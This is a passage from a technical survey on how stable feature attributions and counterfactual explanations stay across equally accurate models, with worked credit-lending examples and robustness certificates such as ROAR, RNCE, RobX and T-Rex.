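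How closely models appear to agree about which features matter can depend on the measure. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares models that use 47 features of a shipment. The full rankings from different types of model had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, where 1 means identical order. But for the top five features, the average Jaccard similarity (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.44, or about three shared features out of five. The correlations were high because most of the 47 features had little importance in every model. The top-five overlap is more relevant to an applicant who hears only the main reasons.

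### The same decisions for different reasons

A vote count misses this kind of disagreement, because all three models refuse the applicant. Many attribution methods for neural networks use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson prove that for any yes-or-no classifier, they can construct another that makes identical decisions but has the gradients of an unrelated function almost everywhere. They add a constant to the unrelated function wherever the original classifier approves and subtract one wherever it refuses. This doesn't change the gradient, so only a thin strip near the decision boundary needs different treatment.

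Ordinary training needn't produce such a model, but their experiments show that large differences do occur. On German Credit, networks with different starting weights shared on average 27% of their top five features for the same person, or just over one feature. Two random people assessed by a single network shared 20%. Retraining therefore changed a person's top features almost as much as switching to a different person would. On a Taiwanese credit dataset the figures were 76% and 55%, so the problem was much milder. These attributions are raw gradients, and other methods may be more stable.

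A selective ensemble abstains when its members disagree too much. At the 5% significance level, an ensemble of ten models makes a prediction only if at least nine agree. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. That is why the five-model ensembles never contradicted each other. With ten models, the abstention rate was 29% on German Credit and 4% on the Taiwanese data.

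The test looks only at predictions, so a selective ensemble with enough members like the three in the table would refuse the applicant without flagging any disagreement about debt. The researchers did get more consistent attributions from ensembles, but mostly by averaging the members' attributions. Abstaining helped further where it was common. If the attributions of two single models have correlation $r$, and their differences are independent noise around a shared pattern, averages over two separate groups of $n$ models have correlation

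$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For German Credit, $r$ was 0.28, which gives 0.85 for averages over groups of 15 models. Averaging makes the group results repeatable without reducing the disagreement between individual models.

### Keeping only the rankings that every good model supports

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, report only the statements that hold for every model whose loss is below a chosen limit. They first keep the features whose attributions have the same sign in all these models. Among those, feature $j$ ranks at least as high as feature $i$ only if

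$$|\phi_i(M', x_0)| \le |\phi_j(M', x_0)| \quad \text{for every good model } M',$$

where $\phi_i(M', x_0)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for the applicant's file $x_0$. The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs undecided.

In the example, savings outweighs income in all three models, so that ranking holds. Savings outweighs debt only in models 1 and 2, and debt outweighs income only in models 1 and 3, so those rankings remain undecided. The lender can say that all three features counted against the applicant and that savings mattered more than income. The lender has to compare savings with income within each model to establish that ranking, because their ranges across models overlap. Income contributes 0.18 in model 1, while savings contributes only 0.16 in model 2.

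Laberge and colleagues prove that every ranking in the partial order also holds when one averages the attributions or the ranks. If savings outweighs income in every model, it also does so on average. The reverse is false, since the average in the table puts debt above income although model 2 does not.

Average attributions can mislead, as in an example with five neural networks trained on simulated data in which two features play exactly symmetrical roles. Four networks ranked one of these features higher, and so did the average, with attributions of 4.65 and 3.90. The ranks had a high consistency score, 0.87 out of 1, but the network that disagreed had the second-lowest error of the five. The partial order correctly leaves the two features undecided and ranks both above a third, weaker one.

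Requiring unanimity also keeps the rankings coherent. Suppose one model ranks savings above debt above income, another ranks debt above income above savings, and a third ranks income above savings above debt. Two of the three models then rank savings above debt, two rank debt above income, and two rank income above savings, so the majority rankings form a circle. A 90% majority is safer but has a similar flaw, because if 90% of models rank savings above debt and 90% rank debt above income, as few as 80% may rank savings above income.

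Laberge and colleagues also argue that a single good model is enough to cast doubt on a claim that 999 others support. That standard is reasonable for judging what the data establish but too strict for forecasting, because a new model from the same source as the 1,000 will very probably agree with the 999. To make a forecast, a lender could treat each comparison of two features as a vote among the models and apply the bounds used for counterfactuals, adjusted for the number of comparisons. HELOC's 23 features form 253 pairs, and either feature in a pair could rank higher. The lender would therefore need about 85 to 90 models to be 95% confident that every unanimous ranking holds in at least 90% of future models.

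Models fitted to real data can still agree to a useful extent. On a census income dataset, Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest containing at least 798 of them. About 54% of the statements that a single model would support held in all these forests. In another test, they fitted models to the risk scores that the COMPAS tool gives defendants, and compared a 22-year-old Black man with a score of 6 to a 54-year-old white man with a score of 3. The best-fitting model attributed part of the difference to race. Among models with up to 2% more loss, the contribution of race was positive in some and negative in others, but age always raised the prediction and mattered most. These models used only seven features, while COMPAS uses 137, so the result doesn't settle how COMPAS itself treats race.

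### From a range to a distribution

So far the attributions have concerned one person. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a model depends on a feature overall. They scramble the feature, so that each person's value comes from someone else, and compare the losses:

$$\mathrm{MR}(M) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } M \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } M}.$$

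An $\mathrm{MR}$ of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and an $\mathrm{MR}$ of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the model's loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest $\mathrm{MR}$ in the Rashomon set. If the top of the range is low, the lender can drop the feature with little increase in loss. If the bottom is high, every good model relies heavily on the feature.

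The range can be wide even when the models all make the same predictions. Suppose a lender has two identical records of income, one from payslips and one from bank statements, and predicts a quantity equal to income plus noise with the same variance as income. A model can put weight $a$ on the payslips and $1-a$ on the statements, and its predictions are the same for every $a$. With squared loss, its reliance on the payslips is $1 + 2a^2$, which rises from 1 to 3 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1. For such cases, Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version of reliance that scrambles a feature only among people who match on the others. Here it equals 1 for every model, because the payslips add no information to the statements.

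They also fitted linear models to increasingly curved data to test how well the range captures how much the true relationship relies on a feature when the models are too simple. Bootstrap intervals for model class reliance were two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals, and they remained valid at moderate curvature, where the ordinary ones began to fail. With strong curvature both failed, and more data generally made the errors worse by narrowing the intervals around a biased answer.

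The range also depends heavily on the sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from a dataset of 124 records. The Rashomon set contained ten models for some samples and more than ten thousand for others. On their scale, where 0 means no importance, one feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst with the first sample would conclude that a good model need not rely on the feature, while an analyst with the second would conclude that all good models do.

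Their remedy is to find the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(D_b)$ for each bootstrap sample $D_b$, compute the fraction of its models in which the importance $I_j$ of feature $j$ is at most $t$, and average over samples:

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(t) = \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\left[\frac{|\{M' \in \mathcal{R}(D_b) : I_j(M') \le t\}|}{|\mathcal{R}(D_b)|}\right].$$

This gives a distribution of importance in which each sample has equal weight, regardless of how many good models it has. With 738 samples, the estimate at any chosen $t$ is within 0.05 of its limit with 95% confidence.

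Donnelly and colleagues used it to look for genes that predict high levels of HIV activity in infected cells. The gene LINC00486, which earlier work had not linked to HIV, had positive importance with probability 78.4%. Yet its model class reliance range included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. These figures are compatible because the range shows whether there is any good model that doesn't rely on the gene, while the distribution shows how common such models are.

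The 78.4% counts every good decision tree in a sample equally, however rarely training would produce it, so it is not a forecast for the next model. The theorem linking the distribution to the process that generated the data also assumes that models with similar losses give features similar importance, an assumption that the two income records violate.

### A different class of model

Retraining only one kind of model may miss most of the disagreement. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four types of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using three random seeds. The study kept only the roughly 68% of test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, then compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, making 93,510 comparisons.

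The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Overall, 35.4% of the comparisons had a correlation below 0.5, and 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, which are the ones people would hear about. XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, and logistic regression made the same predictions for 200 people in the census data, but the main reasons were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An audit for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the model.

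A further experiment added neural networks.

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

One cause of disagreement is that a linear model cannot represent interactions. Its SHAP value for savings is a fixed weight times the difference between the applicant's savings and the average. In a tree, the effect of savings can depend on income, so the SHAP value for savings can too.

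Thackshanaramana goes further and concludes that the gap is determined by model class rather than training noise. The main evidence is a test on fixed data splits, in which XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that boosted trees are deterministic unless training samples the rows and columns at random. Thackshanaramana used default settings, so the test probably compared each XGBoost model with an exact copy of itself. The neural networks, which do vary with the seed, disagreed with one another almost as often as with models of other classes.

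Measured agreement also depends on the attribution method. With LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.078 on five datasets, compared with 0.261 with SHAP in the main study. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues against calling a model's explanations stable without checking several attribution methods that work in different ways. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* cautions that low agreement does not prove that two models work by different causal mechanisms.

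In the freight study, boosted trees with different seeds had an average top-five similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.44 between different types of model. A company that retrained only its boosted trees would see stable explanations, but switching to another type of model could overturn them. A lender that might switch needs to include the other types in its ensemble, even though fewer rankings will then hold across all the models.

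Agreement across model classes seems to have some predictive value. Thackshanaramana averaged the rank correlations among four of the five models and checked the result against the fifth. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when the average was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The cut-offs came from the same data as the test, and four of the five models were tree-based, so a model from a new class might agree less often.

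### When the average describes no model

An average attribution may not describe any model that the lender uses. If model 3 in the table is the base model, debt was the largest reason for the refusal. Savings rank first in the average, so a lender that reported the average would misinform the applicant about the decision.

Defenders of averaging usually reply that an average across models reflects what the data support rather than what one model happens to do. Fisher and colleagues likewise want their range to reflect "the nature of the prediction problem itself". This is a good answer for a biologist looking for genes, to whom any single model is only a tool, but a poor one for an applicant who asks why she was refused. The average also depends on which models the analyst includes, so an average over four tree-based models and one linear model mostly reflects the tree-based models.

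The objection does not apply if the lender makes decisions with the models' average probability. The SHAP attributions of an average model equal the average of its members' attributions, so the averaged attributions describe the deployed model exactly.

The partial order avoids the problem differently, because its statements are true of every model in the set, including the base model. The lender can give the applicant model 3's attributions as the reasons for its decision, and add that savings outweighed income in every comparable model but debt did not rank first in all of them. If she applies again after an update, savings should be more likely to still rank above income than debt is to still rank first, provided that the new model resembles those in the set.

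## Guarantees from parameter bounds and local stability

The methods so far predict how the next model will behave by training others like it. A lender that can't train that many models can instead use its existing model and assume a limit on how much the update will change it. Some methods assume a limit on how far each parameter (a weight or a bias) will move. Others check how steady the model's output is around the counterfactual. Several come with proofs, but the lender always has to specify how large a change it expects.

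### Every change inside a box

Take a linear model with two features, weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of 0. It approves when the score $x_1 - x_2$ is at least zero, and at the counterfactual $x' = (2, 1)$ the score is 1. Suppose an update can move each weight and the bias by at most $r$. The most damaging update lowers all three by the full amount, which gives

$$2(1-r) + 1(-1-r) - r = 1 - 4r.$$

The counterfactual therefore stays valid under every such update if $r$ is below 0.25. This is a certificate, a proof that a counterfactual stays valid over a stated set of models. It covers infinitely many models, none of which need to be trained.

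A larger radius requires a more distant counterfactual. If the second feature stays at 1, the first has to reach $(1+2r)/(1-r)$.

| Largest change to each parameter, $r$ | Lowest certified value of the first feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.75 | 10.00 |

At $r = 1$ no value is high enough, because an update could reduce the first weight to zero.

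Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, built an early search method on this idea. Their method, ROAR, looks for the counterfactual that does best under the worst permitted change $\Delta$ to the parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \max_{\|\Delta\| \le r} \; \mathrm{loss}\big(M_{\theta+\Delta}(x'), y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x_0, x').$$

It alternates between finding the parameter change that most harms the current counterfactual and moving the counterfactual a little to reduce the resulting loss. Upadhyay and colleagues set $r$ to 0.1 for features with unit variance, reasoning that regular updates change a model only slightly.

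For a neural network, ROAR first uses LIME to fit a linear model around the applicant's file, then protects the counterfactual against changes in that linear model's weights. Jiang and colleagues warn in their survey that a method can lose its theoretical properties when it relies on such a surrogate. ROAR's own results show this problem. For a logistic regression on small-business loans, 98% of ROAR's counterfactuals stayed valid when the model was replaced by one trained on data from a different period, compared with 31% of ordinary counterfactuals. But for a neural network on German Credit, only 78% of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid even for the network already in use.

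Later work found that the changes ROAR recommends are often larger than robustness requires. ROAR relies on finding the worst model at each step, and *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that gradient ascent can find a local maximum that may not be the worst case. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, compared ROAR with an exact algorithm for linear models. They scored each counterfactual by adding its loss under the worst permitted model to its weighted distance. On the small-business loans with $r = 0.5$, this sum averaged 2.10 for ROAR and 0.53 for the exact algorithm. With neural networks, *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) found that ROAR's average distance could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the dataset.

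Kyaw and colleagues also suggest limiting the total change across all parameters, because letting every parameter move by $r$ at once can mean that recourse requires large changes to the input. In the linear example, the worst update would then apply the whole allowed change to the first weight, since that feature has the largest value. The score would fall to $1 - 2r$, and the certified radius would double to 0.5. Recourse can require smaller changes under this limit partly because it protects against fewer models.

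Their proof sketch assumes that the worst update changes only one parameter, so it covers this case but not the other limits they claim the theorem covers. For example, suppose the straight-line distance between the old and new parameters is limited to $r = 0.45$. Changing only the first weight leaves a score of 0.10, but spreading the change over all three parameters lowers it to −0.10. This gap does not affect the linear-model results they report with their new algorithm, because those results use the total-change limit.

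### Certifying a neural network

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) replaces each parameter $\theta_i$ with the interval $[\theta_i - r, \theta_i + r]$ and propagates these intervals through the network to get an interval of outputs for each input. If the whole output interval for a counterfactual is on the approval side of the threshold, every model with parameters in these intervals approves the applicant. If the output interval crosses the threshold, the method treats the counterfactual as not robust.

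One can write the linear example as a small network. One hidden unit passes on $x_1$, another passes on $x_2$, each replaces negative values with zero, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. The score at $(2, 1)$ is still 1. If all nine weights and biases may move by $r$, the first hidden unit can fall to $2 - 4r$ and the second can rise to $1 + 4r$. The lowest possible score is then

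$$(1-r)(2-4r) - (1+r)(1+4r) - r = 1 - 12r.$$

The certified radius drops from 0.25 to 0.083, although the two models make the same predictions for everyone whose features are positive. A given radius can therefore be a much stronger assumption for one architecture than for another.

In deeper networks, several units share the previous layer's outputs. Interval arithmetic may then combine extremes that no single model could produce, which makes the output interval too wide. Jiang and colleagues instead use a mixed-integer linear program. The program represents whether each hidden unit is on or off, and solving it gives the lowest possible score.

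Their RNCE method (robust nearest-neighbour counterfactual explanations) applies this test to the training records and returns the nearest one that passes. It can then move the counterfactual back towards the applicant in small steps, keeping only points that also pass. If at least one suitable training record passes, RNCE will find a certified counterfactual.

The proof covers every permitted parameter change, however unlikely. It requires full access to the network, and it takes a lot of computation even for the small networks in the experiments, which had two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units. On HELOC, finding counterfactuals for 20 people took 33 seconds with a small radius and 11 minutes with a larger one. Kostrzewa and colleagues point out that formal methods of this kind define model change purely as a change in the weights. The guarantee therefore does not cover a wider network or a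 switch to a random forest, however large the permitted weight changes are.

### Sampling from the box

*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) avoids the NP-hard exact computation by sampling. Its method, APΔS, draws random models from within the parameter bounds and checks whether the counterfactual is valid for all of them.

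The formula for a unanimous vote of retrained models also applies here. For 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box accepts the counterfactual, the number of random models that must all accept is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.995} \approx 1{,}378.$$

Marzari and colleagues print the share of the box that may still refuse as 0.05, but it should be 0.005.

APΔS also searches for the largest radius that passes. It starts at 0.0001 and doubles the radius until a sampled model rejects the counterfactual, then repeatedly halves the gap between the last success and the first failure. Reaching a radius of about 0.1 takes about twenty tests, each of which may pass by luck, so the chance of a wrong answer could be as high as 2%. Using about 1,976 draws per test would reduce that chance to 0.1%. The extra draws take little compute because making another random copy of a network requires no training.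 For the same reason, the lender can test every candidate counterfactual on fresh draws and largely avoid the lucky passes that affect BetaRCE.

In the linear example, the worst-case certificate holds up to a radius of 0.25. The share of models that return a refusal reaches 0.5% only at a radius of 0.31, and is about 8% at 0.50. The gap between the worst-case radius and the 0.5% radius widens as the number of parameters grows, because random changes mostly cancel out. If 1,000 parameters affect the score equally, the 0.5% radius is about 21 times the worst-case radius.

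Marzari and colleagues found that APΔS certified much larger radii than the exact method on all four of their datasets, and they conclude that worst-case guarantees may be too strict. But the comparison also shows how harmless random changes are, and training changes parameters together rather than at random. If new repayment records show that savings matter less than the lender thought, many weights will shift to reduce the influence of savings. The 99.5% therefore applies to models drawn uniformly from the box, and the share of real updates that would make the model refuse the applicant could be very different.

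### Where the radius comes from

Jiang and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the radius. A lender that updates its network by training it further on new records can try this on data it already has and measure how far the parameters move. They acknowledge that the distance can be arbitrarily large if the lender retrains from scratch. In that case, they recommend training several new models and raising the radius until the certified counterfactuals for a separate group of people are valid under all of them.

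On Give Me Some Credit, the first approach gave a radius of 0.091, based on further training with 10% of the new data, and the second gave 0.02. RNCE's counterfactuals were about twice as far from the original inputs with the larger radius (0.084 compared with 0.040), so people would have to change more. This had no visible benefit, since all the counterfactuals stayed valid under the 15 retrained networks in the final test with either radius.

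In the second approach, the lender tunes the radius until the counterfactuals pass a test on retrained models, which may lie far outside the box. This changes what the certificate means, because the radius no longer describes how far an update moves the parameters. The evidence for robustness then comes from the retrained models, and Jiang and colleagues used ten. By the formula for a unanimous vote, ten acceptances support a robustness of only 74% at 95% confidence, even for a counterfactual chosen in advance.

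Marzari and colleagues measured how much retraining from scratch changes a network. They certified counterfactuals for a network trained on half the data, then trained a new network on all of it.

| Dataset | Certified radius | Largest parameter change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| No2 (air pollution) | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Small-business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 |

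All the counterfactuals stayed valid even though every update fell outside its certified box, so the certificates can't explain their validity. More likely, certification pushed the counterfactuals well away from the decision boundary. The evidence is limited because each dataset had only one retrained network.

Distance between parameters is a poor measure of how differently two networks behave. In the two-unit network above, swapping the hidden units along with their connections changes no predictions, but it changes the output weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1. Each weight moves by 2, which is 24 times the certified radius. Retraining from new starting weights can easily produce this kind of rearrangement. Small parameter changes can also have large effects, which Kyaw and colleagues consider a particular risk in models with many parameters.

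### Steady outputs around the counterfactual

In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) developed RobX, an alternative that uses only the model's outputs. It is designed for models such as XGBoost, whose structure can change a great deal when the data barely change. When they removed a single record from the German Credit dataset and retrained, about 27% of the counterfactuals from two standard methods failed.

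RobX draws $K$ random points $X_i$ from a bell-shaped distribution around the counterfactual, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature. If $p(X_i)$ is the base model's probability of approval at each point, the score is

$$S_{\mathrm{RobX}}(x') = \bar p - \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(p(X_i) - \bar p\big)^2},$$

the mean minus the standard deviation. RobX takes a counterfactual from any other method and moves it towards the nearest approved training record whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$, stopping as soon as the counterfactual's own score does.

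Nearby points can stand in for other models because raising the savings threshold by £200 has the same effect on an applicant as taking £200 from her savings. $\sigma$ is therefore a guess about how far the decision boundary will move, much as $r$ is a guess about how far the parameters will move. This works less well if the update changes the relative importance of the features, because the boundary then moves by different amounts for different applicants.

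The score also depends on calibration, meaning whether approval probabilities match real outcomes. Kostrzewa and colleagues object that RobX assumes a well-calibrated model. In the loan example, with $\sigma$ equal to £200, an applicant with £5,500 in savings has a score of about 0.65. If the model's probability curve becomes five times as steep, no decision changes, because the threshold stays at £5,000, but her score rises to about 0.89. With $\tau = 0.8$ she would fail the test under the first model and pass under the second, even though both refuse her if the threshold rises by £600. Kostrzewa and colleagues add that $\tau$ needs careful tuning for each dataset and does not translate into a probability of survival.

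Dutta and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure, but the bound applies to training records that pass the test, and RobX can stop before it reaches one. They also prove that for any tree ensemble there is another under which every counterfactual fails, so any guarantee has to exclude some updates. They limit their aim to small changes, such as retraining on similar data. They argue that a lender might want its advice to change too after a major economic change.

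Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, tried to state the conditions for such a guarantee without limiting the parameters. Their argument is that retrained networks can be far apart in parameters while their predictions on real data hardly differ. They call a change "naturally occurring" if the new model's probability $p'(x)$ meets three conditions:

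1. Averaged over the possible new models, it equals the base model's: $\mathbb{E}[p'(x)] = p(x)$ at every point $x$.
2. There is a limit $G$ on how fast the output of any of these models can change per unit of distance.
3. Its variance is below a small constant wherever real data lie.

Their score subtracts a penalty for the distance to each of $k$ random neighbours:

$$S(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(p(X_i) - G\,\|x' - X_i\|\big).$$

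The theorem needs one more condition. For each possible new model, the average difference between $p$ and $p'$ around the counterfactual must be less than some $\epsilon'$. Then, for any $\epsilon > 2\epsilon'$, and using $G$ for the base model too,

$$\Pr[\,p'(x') \ge S(x') - \epsilon\,] \;\ge\; 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\epsilon^2}{32\,G^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If $S(x') - \epsilon$ is at least one half, the new model will very probably approve. But the bound approaches 1 as the lender samples more neighbours, because the uncertainty it measures comes from that sampling. The condition involving $\epsilon'$ limits the effect of the model change. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, $S(x')$ approaches $p(x')$, and the condition requires the new model's output at the counterfactual to be within $\epsilon'$ of the old one's, so the theorem assumes almost exactly what the lender wants to know.

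The first assumption is also doubtful for counterfactuals. The base model usually comes from a single training run, so we have no reason to expect it to match the average of all possible runs everywhere. A match is especially unlikely at the nearest approved point because of the same selection effect that hurt PPCEF's counterfactuals.

Marzari and colleagues show that random changes within a parameter box can also break this assumption, so the guarantee does not apply in their setting. But the violation in their worked example is tiny, with the average output differing from the base model's 0.52 by about 0.0001.

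In practice, the lender rarely knows $G$, and the penalty can be severe. With HELOC's 23 features and $\sigma = 0.1$, the average neighbour is about 0.47 away, so with $G = 1$ the neighbours' average probability would have to exceed 0.97. Hamman and colleagues therefore replace $G\,\|x' - X_i\|$ with the observed difference $|p(x') - p(X_i)|$. The new score simplifies to

$$\hat S(x') = p(x') - \frac{2}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\,p(x') - p(X_i)\,\big]^+,$$

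which subtracts twice the average shortfall among the neighbours. A neighbour whose probability rises can never lower this score, whereas it can lower RobX's. But $\hat S$ is never smaller than $S$, so a counterfactual can pass the practical test without meeting the condition in the theorem.

Their method, T-Rex, has two versions, both of which use $\hat S$. The first starts from an existing counterfactual and follows the gradient of $\hat S$ until the score reaches $\tau$. The second returns the nearest training record whose score reaches $\tau$. On HELOC, the first version raised average validity under 50 networks with new starting weights from 38.8% to 98.2%, while the distance grew from 0.40 to 1.02. Hamman and colleagues chose $\tau$ to achieve high validity, and a lender doing the same would have to retrain some models to find a value that works.

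## Guarantees over all nearly equally accurate models

A limit on parameter changes can be strict for one network and lenient for another that makes the same predictions. Limiting the loss instead avoids this problem. The lender chooses a class of models and a loss tolerance $\varepsilon$, then checks whether a counterfactual keeps the desired class under every model in the resulting Rashomon set. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its loss, so it can't move the network into or out of the set.

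This approach requires no distribution over models and produces no probabilities. A counterfactual fails if any model in the set rejects it, however unlikely the lender is to train that model.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues use two measures of how far the models in the set can depart from the base model $M$. Ambiguity is the share of people in the training data whose prediction at least one model in the set would change. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single model would change:

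$$\mathrm{Amb}_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{M' \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[M'(x_i) \ne M(x_i)], \qquad \mathrm{Disc}_\varepsilon = \max_{M' \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[M'(x_i) \ne M(x_i)].$$

Their toy problem with four equally accurate classifiers shows the difference. Its 100 points form four groups of 25, and classifier A is the base model.

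| Replacement for A | Groups whose prediction changes | Points changed |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3 and 4 | 50 |
| C | 2 and 4 | 50 |
| D | 1 and 4 | 50 |

No replacement changes more than 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%. Each group's predictions change under at least one replacement, so the ambiguity is 100%. For a lender, discrepancy is the largest share of today's decisions that one new model could overturn, while ambiguity is the share of people whose decision depends on the choice of model.

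To compute ambiguity for linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues use a solver to find, for each person, the most accurate classifier that reverses the base model's prediction. If that classifier's error is within the tolerance, the person's prediction is ambiguous. To compute discrepancy, the solver finds the classifier within the tolerance that agrees least with the base model. Both problems are integer programs, and a solver that runs out of time still returns upper and lower bounds.

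A lender could adapt the first program to test a counterfactual $x'$, although Marx and colleagues don't do this. The program would look for the most accurate linear classifier that refuses $x'$. If that classifier's error exceeds the tolerance, the lender has a certificate that every classifier in the Rashomon set approves $x'$.

Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets about reoffending and failure to appear in court, with a tolerance of one percentage point. It also differed between groups. For predictions of violent rearrest, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

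### Where one can know the whole set

Researchers can list the entire Rashomon set for sparse decision trees, which have few leaves. A tree's usual score is its number of errors plus a penalty for each leaf. Even with 20 yes-or-no features and at most four levels of splits, there are about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees, so an algorithm can't score them one by one.

An algorithm can rule out many trees at once without building them. Suppose the best tree scores 200 and the tolerance allows scores up to 206. If a first split on savings divides the applicants into two groups whose best possible subtrees score 90 and 120, every tree that begins with this split scores at least 210 and falls outside the tolerance. TreeFARMS, the method of *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), is guaranteed to find every tree within the tolerance. The algorithm in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets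 of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces them in order of score, so a user can stop early and still have the best ones.

Exact methods for finding every nearly equally accurate tree need time and memory that grow exponentially with tree depth and the number of features. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) replace the best possible score of each subtree with a quick estimate. This method finds nearly all of these trees much faster, but in general it doesn't guarantee finding all of them.

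These methods also required yes-or-no features, so an analyst had to reduce savings to a few fixed cut-offs, which is a serious restriction for recourse. If the trees can split savings only at £4,000 and £6,000, the list contains no model that starts approving at £5,000 or £5,200, so it can't show whether advice to save £5,050 is safe. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives the first exact method that uses the order of continuous values. If the best tree with a given cut-off exceeds the limit by 4, moving the cut-off past three applicants can't bring it within the limit, because each applicant who changes sides lowers the score by at most 1. The algorithm can therefore skip those neighbouring cut-offs too. In the paper's experiments, coarse cut-offs missed many trees and some of the predictive multiplicity.

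Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, has infinitely many near-best models, but a formula describes them all. Its loss is exactly quadratic in the weights $w$, so the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best weights $w^*$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, w : (w - w^*)^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)(w - w^*) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Here $X$ holds the training records and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

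Vidal and Ferry distinguish methods that list the models in the set from methods that compute only its extremes. Certifying a counterfactual requires only one extreme, the model least favourable to it, so a certificate may be feasible where a list is not. For neural networks, neither is practical without approximation. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, note that complete sets are available for sparse trees and linear models, but their own experiments use a collection of good models from several learning algorithms.

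### What a sample of good models misses

If $S$ is a sample of models from the Rashomon set, the largest value of any quantity over $S$ can't exceed its largest value over the whole set. Ambiguity and discrepancy computed from $S$ are therefore never higher than their values for the whole set. Likewise, the lowest probability of approval at a counterfactual is never lower in the sample than in the set. If a counterfactual fails on any sampled model, it fails somewhere in the set, but passing on every sampled model doesn't guarantee that it passes on the whole set.

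Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions on the COMPAS data with different penalties on the weights, and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, far below the exact values of 44% and 17%. Training more models this way would probably not have closed the gap, because changing the penalty produces only some of the good linear classifiers.

This argument requires every sampled model to belong to the Rashomon set, but many retrained models don't. In the TreeFARMS experiments, most of the trees from resampled data scored too badly on the full data to qualify, and many of the others were duplicates. A bootstrap ensemble is therefore not a sample from the Rashomon set, and its models may disagree more or less than those in the set.

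For neural networks, researchers usually sample by retraining with new seeds and keeping the models whose loss is within the tolerance. In *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, Hsu and colleagues instead apply dropout to a trained network. They delete random weights, or multiply each weight by random noise centred on 1, and check whether the loss stays within the tolerance. Each random draw gives a new model without further training.

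The ridge ellipsoid shows why this can work. Suppose the features are scaled so that $X^\top X = I$, and dropout deletes each weight with probability $q$. The squared change in the weights is then $q\|w^*\|^2$ on average, so the left side of the ellipsoid condition averages $(1+\lambda)q\|w^*\|^2$. By Markov's inequality,

$$\Pr[\text{the new model is in } \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon] \ge 1 - \frac{(1+\lambda)\, q\, \|w^*\|^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

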